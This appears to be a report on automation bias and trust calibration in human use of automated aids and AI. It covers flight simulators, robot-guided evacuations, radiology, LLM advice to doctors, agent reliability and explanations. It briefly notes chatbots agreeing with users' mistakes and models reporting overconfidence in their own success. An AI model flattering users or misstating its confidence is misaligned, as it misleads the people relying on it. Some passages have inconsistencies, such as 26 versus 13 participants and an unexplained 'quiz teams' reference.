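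Experience in a job can make people more resistant to algorithms. Ryan Allen and Prithwiraj Choudhury (2022) found greater aversion among experienced workers, who felt more accountable for the possible consequences of inaccurate advice. Irlenbusch suggests that this aversion may be rational if workers take the blame for a system they don't control. A worker who keeps her own answer because an evaluator would think less of her for switching is in a similar position. In both cases, an employer could change the behaviour by changing who is held responsible for the machine's errors, even if nobody's opinion of the machine changed.

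An experienced worker may also have information that the algorithm lacks. Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) studied experts at supply-chain companies who adjusted algorithms' forecasts. Their large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while their small ones did not help. This may be because people make large changes when they have specific information, such as news of a coming promotion, and small ones when they only want some influence over the forecast. The limit on adjustments worked well for Dietvorst's participants, who had no information beyond what was in the model, but it would have prevented these experts from making their most useful corrections.

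## Why do people follow machines that are wrong?

The supply-chain experts who made large changes to their algorithms' forecasts were using what they knew, but other operators follow a machine's output despite having better evidence in front of them, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did. Researchers call this automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other available evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that this bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

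Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. An operator makes a commission error when she follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite other signs that it is wrong, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's wrong correction. She makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a writer leaves in a misspelling because the program didn't underline it.

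Complacency is monitoring a machine less than one should. An operator can be complacent for months without making an error, as long as the machine keeps working. If it fails silently, her complacency is likely to produce an omission error, so complacency overlaps with automation bias, and researchers divide the two differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues associate automation bias with wrong advice and complacency with missing advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that they overlap and that attention plays a central part in them.

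### An imperfect aid in a flight simulator

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on automation bias that compared people doing a task with an automated aid to people doing it without one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone.

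Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| What the aid did | Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
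|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 follows by subtraction from the other averages. For the six silent events, any button press counted as noticing, which partly explains why the unaided students seem to do so much better on them than on ordinary events.)

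Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not report, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap between aided and unaided students should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid handled more events correctly overall. They gained about 0.13 of a correct response for each event on which the aid was right and lost about 0.52 for each event on which it failed. At those rates, the aid would have helped unless it failed on more than about one event in five. This favours the aid only if all events matter equally, and in a real cockpit some matter more than others.

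Most surprisingly, the students underestimated how reliable the aid was. It announced 94 per cent of events, but on average they thought it had announced only 81 per cent. They underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount, and all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. By these estimates they trusted the aid too little, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Calibrating their trust better would have meant trusting the aid more, so it would not have helped them.

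### Effort, attention, authority and responsibility

If overtrust doesn't explain the errors, another possible explanation is that people follow the machine to avoid the work of checking for themselves. Skitka's data give this limited support. Students with the aid found the task as difficult as those without it, reported trying as hard, and were no better with the joystick, so any effort the aid saved did not show in the rest of their work.

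There is more evidence for divided attention as an explanation. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The operator may then not look at a gauge, or may look without taking in what it shows. This happens even to experienced professionals. In a 2005 simulation by Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman, air traffic controllers used a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer of them detected the conflict than when they worked without the device.

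An operator may also see the contrary evidence and discount it because she thinks the machine has analysed the situation better than she can. In Skitka's experiment, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.59). Their belief was true on average, which makes this form of deference hard to train away. To avoid these errors, they would have had to keep relying on the aid in general while doubting it on the twelve events that mattered.

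The last proposed explanation is diffused responsibility. People often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, and they may treat a machine as a colleague who shares the work. The more students felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility, the more wrong instructions they tended to follow (a correlation of 0.66). But they reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

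In a follow-up experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly either alone or in pairs. Pairs made as many errors as single students. That may be because each partner relied on the other to watch, but divided attention could by itself explain the result, since the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve. Ordering students to verify every instruction did not reliably reduce errors either. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. This fits the idea that the two have partly different causes. A student who knows about commission errors can check an instruction when it appears, but nothing reminds her to look for an event that the aid has missed.

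Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, attributed the problem to the operator's job, whereas the explanations above concern the operator's mind. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), she argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to do the remaining tasks and monitor the machine. The operator no longer practises the automated work but must take over when conditions are unusual and the work is hardest. The rest of the time, the operator watches a process in which almost nothing happens, a task that is exhausting and that people do badly. Bainbridge concluded that such an operator needs more training than one who does everything by hand.

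### Following a robot through smoke

People who have just watched a machine fail have good reason to doubt it. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would act on that reason when they had to decide quickly. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. For some of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. A hidden researcher controlled the robot throughout.

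While each volunteer sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door to find the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

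All 13 people followed the robot, which is striking, but the sample is small. By the usual statistical standard, the true rate could be as low as 79 per cent. It is also less clear than the paper's title suggests that these people overtrusted the robot. The robot pointed to a real exit, and the route they already knew led through a hallway full of smoke. Its earlier mistake was in finding a conference room, which is weak evidence about whether it could guide people to an exit.

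Better evidence of overtrust comes from other volunteers, some of whom followed the robot's directions even when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. But GTRI reports that people questioned the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, so they were not following it blindly.

A more basic objection is that the volunteers may have trusted the experimenters, not the robot. They knew they were taking part in a university study, so they could reasonably assume that the researchers had tested the robot and would not let it lead anyone into a fire, or that following it was part of the task. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure, but that authority may have come from the researchers.

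Holbrook, Holman and colleagues designed a virtual-reality experiment that addresses part of this objection (*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, 2023). The participant first tours a building with a robot, which encourages her to explore freely and reminds her that she need not follow it. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a simulated shooting begins. It then gives a series of bad recommendations and finally tries to lead her towards the gunman, away from nearby exits that other people have used to escape. A participant who follows it there is very unlikely to think that the task requires her to.

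Holbrook and colleagues write that participants in early versions took the crisis seriously and behaved much as people had in the physical experiments, but the researchers report no rates. Their design also can't remove the broader form of the objection, because participants in headsets know that the researchers have not put them in front of a real gunman.

Other experiments suggest that people are less likely to follow a robot when they can follow other people. In a simulation in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most people followed a crowd running towards a different exit from the robot's. However, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that explanations made people more likely to follow the robot. The volunteers in the smoky building had nobody else to watch,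 so their behaviour is good evidence of what people do when a machine is their only guide, but weaker evidence that people prefer machines to other guides.

### Does expertise protect people?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how likely an image is to show cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

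| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists did about twice as well as the others. A hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would therefore see almost no difference between juniors and seniors. The very experienced radiologists were still wrong on more than half of the mammograms with bad suggestions. They might have made some of these errors anyway, since the figures don't show how each radiologist would have rated the same images without a suggestion.

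Expertise in AI is different from expertise in the task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied expertise in AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from either a human analyst or an AI system.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. If the pattern holds at work, a short introduction to AI could make some users more likely to accept its errors. But the experiment did not assign people to learn about AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants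 were also members of the public at a screen, whose situation is very different from that of soldiers who would face the consequences of their decisions.

### Doctors and wrong advice from language models

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. One group received unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

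Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The training did not fully protect the physicians from the errors, but because every participant had taken it, the trial can't show whether it helped.

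The gap between the groups also combines the harm of wrong advice with the missed benefit of good advice, because one group had wrong advice on three cases where the other had good advice. Separating these effects requires a condition with no advice, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) included in a study of clinicians who used an image-reading AI. Systematically biased recommendations lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points compared with no AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in a summary of such trials that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

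However, doctors do not always follow a language model's recommendations. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 brought no statistically significant improvement in doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own. Those doctors either failed to get the model's best answers or failed to use them. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI did improve doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with it were not clearly better than the AI alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both a benefit and a harm. The two are compatible because a doctor who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can accept too many wrong answers and too few right ones.

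There is less evidence about how people use AI advice outside medicine. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* reviewed six studies, and only one deliberately introduced AI errors and tracked what people did. In that study, by Artur Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), people noticed that something was wrong but kept following much of the advice, and their reliance on the AI fell less than their stated trust in it.

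The quiz teams rarely missed good AI advice, except when an AI confirmed their own wrong answer. This points to a particular problem with chatbots, because users often reveal what they think in the way they ask a question. If the chatbot agrees with a user's mistake, there is no disagreement to prompt her to check it.

### Are planted errors a fair test?

Researchers plant errors because real ones are too rare to study in a short experiment. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12 per cent of events. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 per cent of the suggestions wrong after the first ten, and Qazi and colleagues altered half of the cases. A hospital would probably not keep a product that failed so often, so people who assume they are using a normal product may have good reason to follow it.

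Suppose a radiologist answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time. She believes that a program is right 95 per cent of the time and that its errors are independent of hers. When they disagree, one of them must be right. The chance that it is the program is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 83%.

She should therefore side with the program, unless she has some special reason to doubt it in this case. Suppose, though, that a researcher has secretly made 30 per cent of its answers wrong. The same calculation now gives the program a 0.14 / 0.38, or about 37 per cent, chance of being right, so she should keep her own answer. If she sides with the program anyway, she is following a policy that would be good if the program were as accurate as she thinks. She has overestimated it, but the researcher gave her that impression, and a short session may not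 give her time to correct it.

Experiments with frequent planted errors can exaggerate how much people overtrust the systems they actually use, and they certainly exaggerate the total harm. If the aid in the flight simulator had failed on 1 event in 100, and students had responded to each kind of event as before, those with the aid would have handled about 12 more events correctly than those without it, instead of five.

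In another respect, such experiments may overstate how vigilant people are, because frequent errors put participants on their guard. Parasuraman and Manzey's review includes evidence that complacency falls sharply when a machine's reliability varies over time instead of staying constant. An operator whose system fails once a year doesn't have frequent errors to keep her alert. She may see far fewer errors than the radiologists did but accept a larger share of them.

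In studies that plant errors in a system's output, the kind of error matters as well as the number. Real systems often fail on cases that people also find hard, such as a faint shadow on a poor image. Participants will catch more errors than they would at work if the researcher plants them on easy cases, and fewer if the researcher picks the most plausible wrong answers. A fair estimate would need a system's own errors at their natural rate, which would take a very long study. Planted errors are good evidence that people often fail to recognise wrong output, but poor evidence of how much operators rely on a system compared with how much they should.

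### Missing a rare error while monitoring well

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a system's fault does not prove that an operator is complacent. To show complacency, one has to know how often she should have checked the system and show that she checked it less often than that.

Sometimes an operator is right not to check a system's outputs at all. Suppose a system makes one error in 10,000 outputs, each error costs $500, and a check costs $1 and catches nine errors in ten. A check then saves an average of 0.0001 × $500 × 0.9, or 4.5 cents, which is less than the $1 it costs. The operator is therefore right to check nothing, even though she will never catch an error.

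An operator might still check 5 per cent of outputs at random to see whether the error rate is rising. If the system makes ten errors during her time in the job, she has a 4.5 per cent chance of catching each one. The chance that she catches none is 0.955^10, or about 63 per cent. Most operators who follow this policy faithfully will catch no errors, and a manager who looks only at caught errors could not tell them from operators who never check.

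Dividing attention has the same effect when an operator watches a continuous process. In Skitka's simulation, a gauge that moved into the red returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. A student who glanced at the gauges every 17 seconds would miss about 41 per cent of unannounced gauge faults, the same share of unannounced events that the aided students missed. That may have been a sensible way to divide attention, because the joystick task never stopped and the aid announced 94 per cent of events, but the students had been told to respond to everything.

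This defence works better for omission errors than for commission errors. When the aid gave an instruction, the student knew which gauge to check, and checking took only a moment. About 1 instruction in 16 was wrong, so checking was worthwhile if avoiding a wrong response mattered more than 16 times as much as the effort of checking. But a student in a laboratory lost nothing by pressing the wrong button, and may not have thought checking was worth the effort.

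Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave professional pilots in a simulator a false automated alert of an engine fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, even though shutting down a working engine is far more serious than taking a moment to check the instruments. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine on such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle.

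## Does predictable behaviour help people judge when to trust a machine?

Skitka's students in the flight simulator needed to know which of their aid's instructions would be wrong, and doubting all of them more would not have helped them identify these. When a machine behaves predictably, an operator can sometimes know in advance which of its instructions will be wrong.

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study of military AI, Holland Michel (2020) separates predictability from understandability. A system is predictable if it does what we expect, and understandable if it does so for reasons we can follow.

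A system can be predictable without being understandable, or the other way round. Suppose a trained program in a packing shed rejects bruised apples. A packer who has worked beside it for a year can predict that it will also reject any apple with a leaf stuck to it, though neither she nor its developers know why. A cheap robot vacuum cleaner, on the other hand, may turn in a random direction whenever it hits something. Anyone can understand why it turned, but nobody can predict where in the room it will be in ten minutes.

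Predictability also depends on who is predicting and where. For example, the leaf would surprise a packer on her first day. Spazian and colleagues stress that neither quality is fixed or universally measurable, because both vary with the operator's capacity to understand the system and with the environment. Calling a system predictable therefore means little unless one also says for whom and in what conditions.

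### What "predictable" can mean

People may call a machine predictable because its error rate is stable, because it gives the same output for the same task, or because an operator can foresee which cases it will get wrong. Suppose a clerk can use one of three programs to decide whether her company should pay an invoice. Each program is right on about 90 per cent of invoices, and the clerk alone is right on 80 per cent of invoices of every kind.

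| | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices it gets wrong | About ten at random, different on each run | The same ten, with nothing in common that the clerk can see | The ten handwritten ones |
| Stable error rate over many invoices? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same output when repeated? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the clerk foresee its errors? | No | No | Yes |
| Her best score from a single run | 90 | 90 | 98 |

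With A or B, the clerk should expect a 90 per cent chance of a right decision on every invoice. This is correct on average but gives her no reason to accept one decision and question another, so the best she can do is accept them all. With C, she can accept the decisions on the 90 typed invoices and judge the ten handwritten ones herself, getting about eight of them right. Only C lets her calibrate her trust case by case, because only with C can she form an expectation, before she acts, that rises and falls with the program's chance of being right.

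Getting the same output every time is less useful than it sounds. If the clerk runs A twice, the two decisions will differ on about 18 invoices in 100, and she can check those herself. Where the two runs agree, they are right almost 99 per cent of the time. If she runs B twice, it makes the same ten errors both times, and the agreement may make her more confident for no good reason. B's consistency helps only if somebody finds the ten errors and similar invoices come in again.

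### Mutual predictability

Operators often have to plan their actions around what a machine will do next. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) treat this as a problem of teamwork in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They list four requirements for people who coordinate over an extended task: an often unspoken agreement to work together; mutual predictability; the ability to redirect one another as conditions change; and common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions. They argue that people in closely linked work can plan only if they can accurately predict what the others will do.

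Predictability has to be mutual. If a warehouse robot and a worker meet in an aisle, she needs to know which side it will take, and its software needs to estimate which side she will. Human teammates learn to predict each other through long experience. Organisations with high staff turnover use explicit procedures instead.

Klein and colleagues saw a conflict between predictability and capability. People readily hand tasks to simple, deterministic mechanisms but are usually more reluctant to trust complex ones. A machine that adapts to its operator's working style may also become harder for her to predict, which makes her hesitate to adapt to it. A machine that adapts in a regular way can still become familiar, but the operator has to learn how it changes as well as what it does.

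They also warn that people often predict what a teammate will do by imagining how they would think themselves, which does not usually work with machines. They argue from earlier research and observation, and ran no experiment for the article. Later experiments with language models support the warning.

### How people guess what a language model can do

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict what OpenAI's language model GPT-4o would choose when acting for a human user. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

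People make similar guesses about ability. Someone who can do college physics can almost certainly do elementary mathematics, so a person who sees a model answer a physics question may assume that it can add. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people form expectations about a model's other answers from one they have seen. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked them to revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

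For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that were likely to change it. The changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict. By its predictions, people were more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent). In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour hardly affected expectations about a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer was more likely to change them. This reasoning makes sense when judging a person, because someone who fails at easy things will probably fail at hard ones.

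It can go wrong with a machine. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier, single-variable kind. The second model is never worse on any question. But a user who sees it handle multivariable calculus will naturally assume that it can do the rest. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong, whereas she uses the weaker model only for arithmetic and gets no errors. (The stronger model also does more of her work, so whether she is worse off depends on what the errors cost.)

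Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly tracked the positions of three football players after they swapped places, then failed a question with almost the same wording. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but could not pick out which of two acts was clearly wrong. People who saw the correct answers had become more confident that it would correctly answer the questions it failed.

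Vafa and colleagues concluded that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them when mistakes have serious consequences, but their evidence for this is thin. They scored how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. It scored lowest for users who required 99 per cent confidence, but all eight scores then lay between 0.379 and 0.392. The scores are based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The examples of misplaced confidence are more convincing than the claim that larger models cause more of it.

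In the same year, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models fail on some tasks that people find easy. Their title, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, suggests that scale was not solving the problem. All these models are now well out of date, but researchers have continued to find such failures. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes work by Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) on "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that would be easy for anyone who understood it. For instance, a model may define metaphor correctly but fail to recognise metaphors in a text.

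Researchers call such an uneven pattern of abilities "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a discovery problem, in which a model's usefulness depends on both its average quality and whether users can find the areas where it is reliable. The clerk has this problem with Program B, because a model can be excellent on average and still give its user no sign of where it will fail.

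It is less clear that people judge a machine more harshly for failing at an easy task than at a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people could use an AI system to generate diagrams. The researchers made the system err 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the time, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used it less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, contrary to the researchers' expectation.

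A non-significant result doesn't show that difficulty made no difference, and producing diagrams is a different task from judging answers to exam questions. People may also have learned not to read much into an AI's failure on an easy task. If a system's abilities are jagged, such a failure is weaker evidence about harder tasks than a person's would be. Treating errors on easy and hard tasks alike may then be reasonable, though it would still leave users without a good way to predict the next error.

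### Have AI agents become more predictable?

AI agents, which carry out tasks through many actions, add another difficulty because the same request can lead to different actions on different days. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured how agents' behaviour changed as they became more accurate. They use "reliability" for a group of properties separate from accuracy, whereas elsewhere in this report it means the share of cases a system gets right.

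The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The second was 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The researchers left out another 24 airline tasks because they contained errors.

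| Property | How the researchers measured it | Result in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Whether five attempts at the same task all succeed or all fail | Still low, with little improvement |
| Robustness to faults and changed formats | Accuracy under those conditions, divided by normal accuracy | Near the maximum for most models, old and new |
| Robustness to rewording | Accuracy on paraphrased instructions, divided by normal accuracy | Modest improvement in general |
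| Calibration | How closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | Whether successes get higher stated confidence than failures | Generally better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA |

These properties improved much less than accuracy did over 24 months of model releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The agents coped well when a tool failed but often did worse when an instruction was reworded. They also tended to choose similar kinds of action on each attempt but carry them out in a different order.

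The consistency result needs some care. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate

consistency = (2 × share of attempts that succeed − 1)²

and average the results. An agent that succeeds on all five attempts scores 1, and so does an agent that fails on all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that used to fail a hard task every time and now solves it three times in five has become more useful, but its score on that task has dropped from 1 to 0.04. This may be part of the reason why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers themselves suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between attempts.

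They answer the objection that models will become reliable simply by getting better. They concede that a model that is always right is also always consistent, but current agents are far from that, and two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on the same tasks each time, so its developers can find and fix the failures, while the other fails on different tasks each time. The argument is sound, but the agents were tested on only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general.

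Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean a combination of calibration and discrimination. They measured both using the agent's ratings of its own confidence, collected after it had finished, so the study did not test whether people could foresee its failures. The ratings could still help an operator, but calibration alone would not be enough. If an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time and always reports 80 per cent confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but the operator cannot tell from its reports which results to check. That requires discrimination, meaning that the agent reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. Discrimination is one of the properties that have improved least.

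Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found much the same in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, which tested whether models could predict their own success. Every model was overconfident. Most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at it, except among Anthropic's Claude models. Operators can therefore expect current models' predictions to be some help in anticipating failures, but not much more help with each new release.

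### Is predictability enough?

Some writers on military AI argue that soldiers don't need explanations if they can predict what a system will do and respond accordingly. On this view, soldiers should train with a system until they know its behaviour, and explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair it. Similarly, most drivers know how their brakes will behave on a wet road without knowing how the brakes work.

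The main objection is that practice teaches an operator only about the conditions in which she has practised. Suppose a program is right on 99 per cent of familiar cases and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and 1 case in 50 is unfamiliar. After months of work, the operator expects it to be right 99 per cent of the time. It is right 98.2 per cent of the time overall, so she has little reason to revise her estimate. But she overtrusts it by 39 percentage points on the unfamiliar cases, which account for about 45 per cent of its errors. Constant reliability may also make her complacent.

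Smooth performance can even hide the change from familiar to unfamiliar conditions. Klein and colleagues describe flight automation that compensates for ice on a wing without showing the crew that it is doing so. The aircraft flies as they expect until the automation nears its limit. The crew may then take over too late, or be unprepared when the aircraft suddenly handles badly.

Article 36, an organisation that works on weapons policy, argues that users who don't sufficiently understand an autonomous weapon will also lose the ability to predict its behaviour. That seems too strong for familiar conditions, where the packer can predict the apple program from experience, but more plausible for unfamiliar ones. If the shed starts to pack pears, she won't know from her year with apples whether a leaf still matters, but she might if she knows why the program rejected the leaf.

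Limits on what a machine may do offer some protection even when people can't tell whether it is right. Klein and colleagues recommend policies, which are rules that restrict an agent's actions and that people can change while it is working. If an invoice program cannot pay more than $500 without approval, the clerk knows the most that one wrong payment can cost, even on an invoice unlike any she has seen. She still can't tell whether the program is right about that invoice, but she can decide how carefully to check it.

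The objection therefore applies mainly to predictions based on a long run of successes. The clerk who uses Program C has a better basis for trust because she has seen it fail and knows which invoices it gets wrong. An operator who has only seen a system succeed can predict its daily results just as accurately, but she has no evidence of where its competence ends. Trainers could provide that evidence by including cases the system gets wrong, and could test her by asking her to predict its results on new kinds of cases before showing her the results.

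## Does understanding how a machine works help people judge when to trust it?

The clerk could foresee Program C's errors because she had already seen it fail on handwritten invoices. She has no such record for an unfamiliar kind of invoice, but she might still judge the program's decision if she could follow its reasons. Researchers in explainable AI develop ways to show people those reasons. An explanation may, for example, highlight the words in a text that most influenced the decision, or give an argument in ordinary language. Developers can also build a model simple enough for people to follow from start to finish.

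The argument that this will help has five steps:

1. The explanation shows the reasons that really produced the output.
2. The operator understands them.
3. She can tell good reasons from bad ones.
4. Right outputs come with good reasons, and wrong outputs with bad ones.
5. She therefore accepts the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones.

Much explanation software only approximates the model it describes, so its explanations can mislead. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. One heatmap showed which parts of a dog photograph a program had treated as evidence for a Siberian husky. A second heatmap, of the program's evidence for a transverse flute, looked almost the same. Someone who saw only the first could have gained false confidence in the program.

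People can fail to understand a model even when they can see all of its workings. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what a model would predict and how its prediction would change if the input changed slightly. They made more mistakes when the calculation involved more operations.

Step 4 can fail even for an operator who understands everything. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, points out that a system may be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one. Suppose a program names the faulty part in a broken lift, choosing from many possible parts, and is right in 80 cases out of 100. It also shows the sensor readings that influenced it. These look sensible to the engineer in 90 per cent of the right diagnoses and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. She accepts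 the 86 diagnoses that look sensible, of which 72 are right. She makes the other 14 herself and gets 60 per cent of them right. Her total is about 80.4 correct diagnoses, compared with 80 if she had accepted everything without studying the explanations.

### Showing people the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used four experiments with 3,800 people to test whether understanding a model helps people judge when to trust it. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up fixed amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. Some saw these amounts and others saw only the prediction. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions almost always made the same predictions, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

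People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the outputs of the eight-fact model. Following either model exactly would have made them more accurate.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and did not adjust for the odd combination. People who could see the formula corrected this inflated price less than people who could not.

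A second experiment, with prices scaled down to a tenth, gave the same result. In the third, people wrote their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula then corrected the error about as well as the others. In the fourth, the difference returned, but it essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. This explanation fits all four results, but participants received a flat fee, so they had little reason to study the formula or the apartment closely.

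In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two-fact formula made first guesses closer to its predictions, even before seeing those predictions, probably because they had started to use the formula themselves. An operator who adopts her machine's method may predict its output better, but her agreement with it is then weaker evidence that the output is right.

### Explanations that persuade

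Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) studied a different kind of understanding: knowing why an aid makes mistakes. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated detector. After seeing it err, they distrusted even a reliable detector. If they learned why it might err, they trusted it and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust. The explanation, which did not tell them how often the detector erred, corrected undertrust in a good detector but gave people a reason to excuse errors they should have counted against a poor one.

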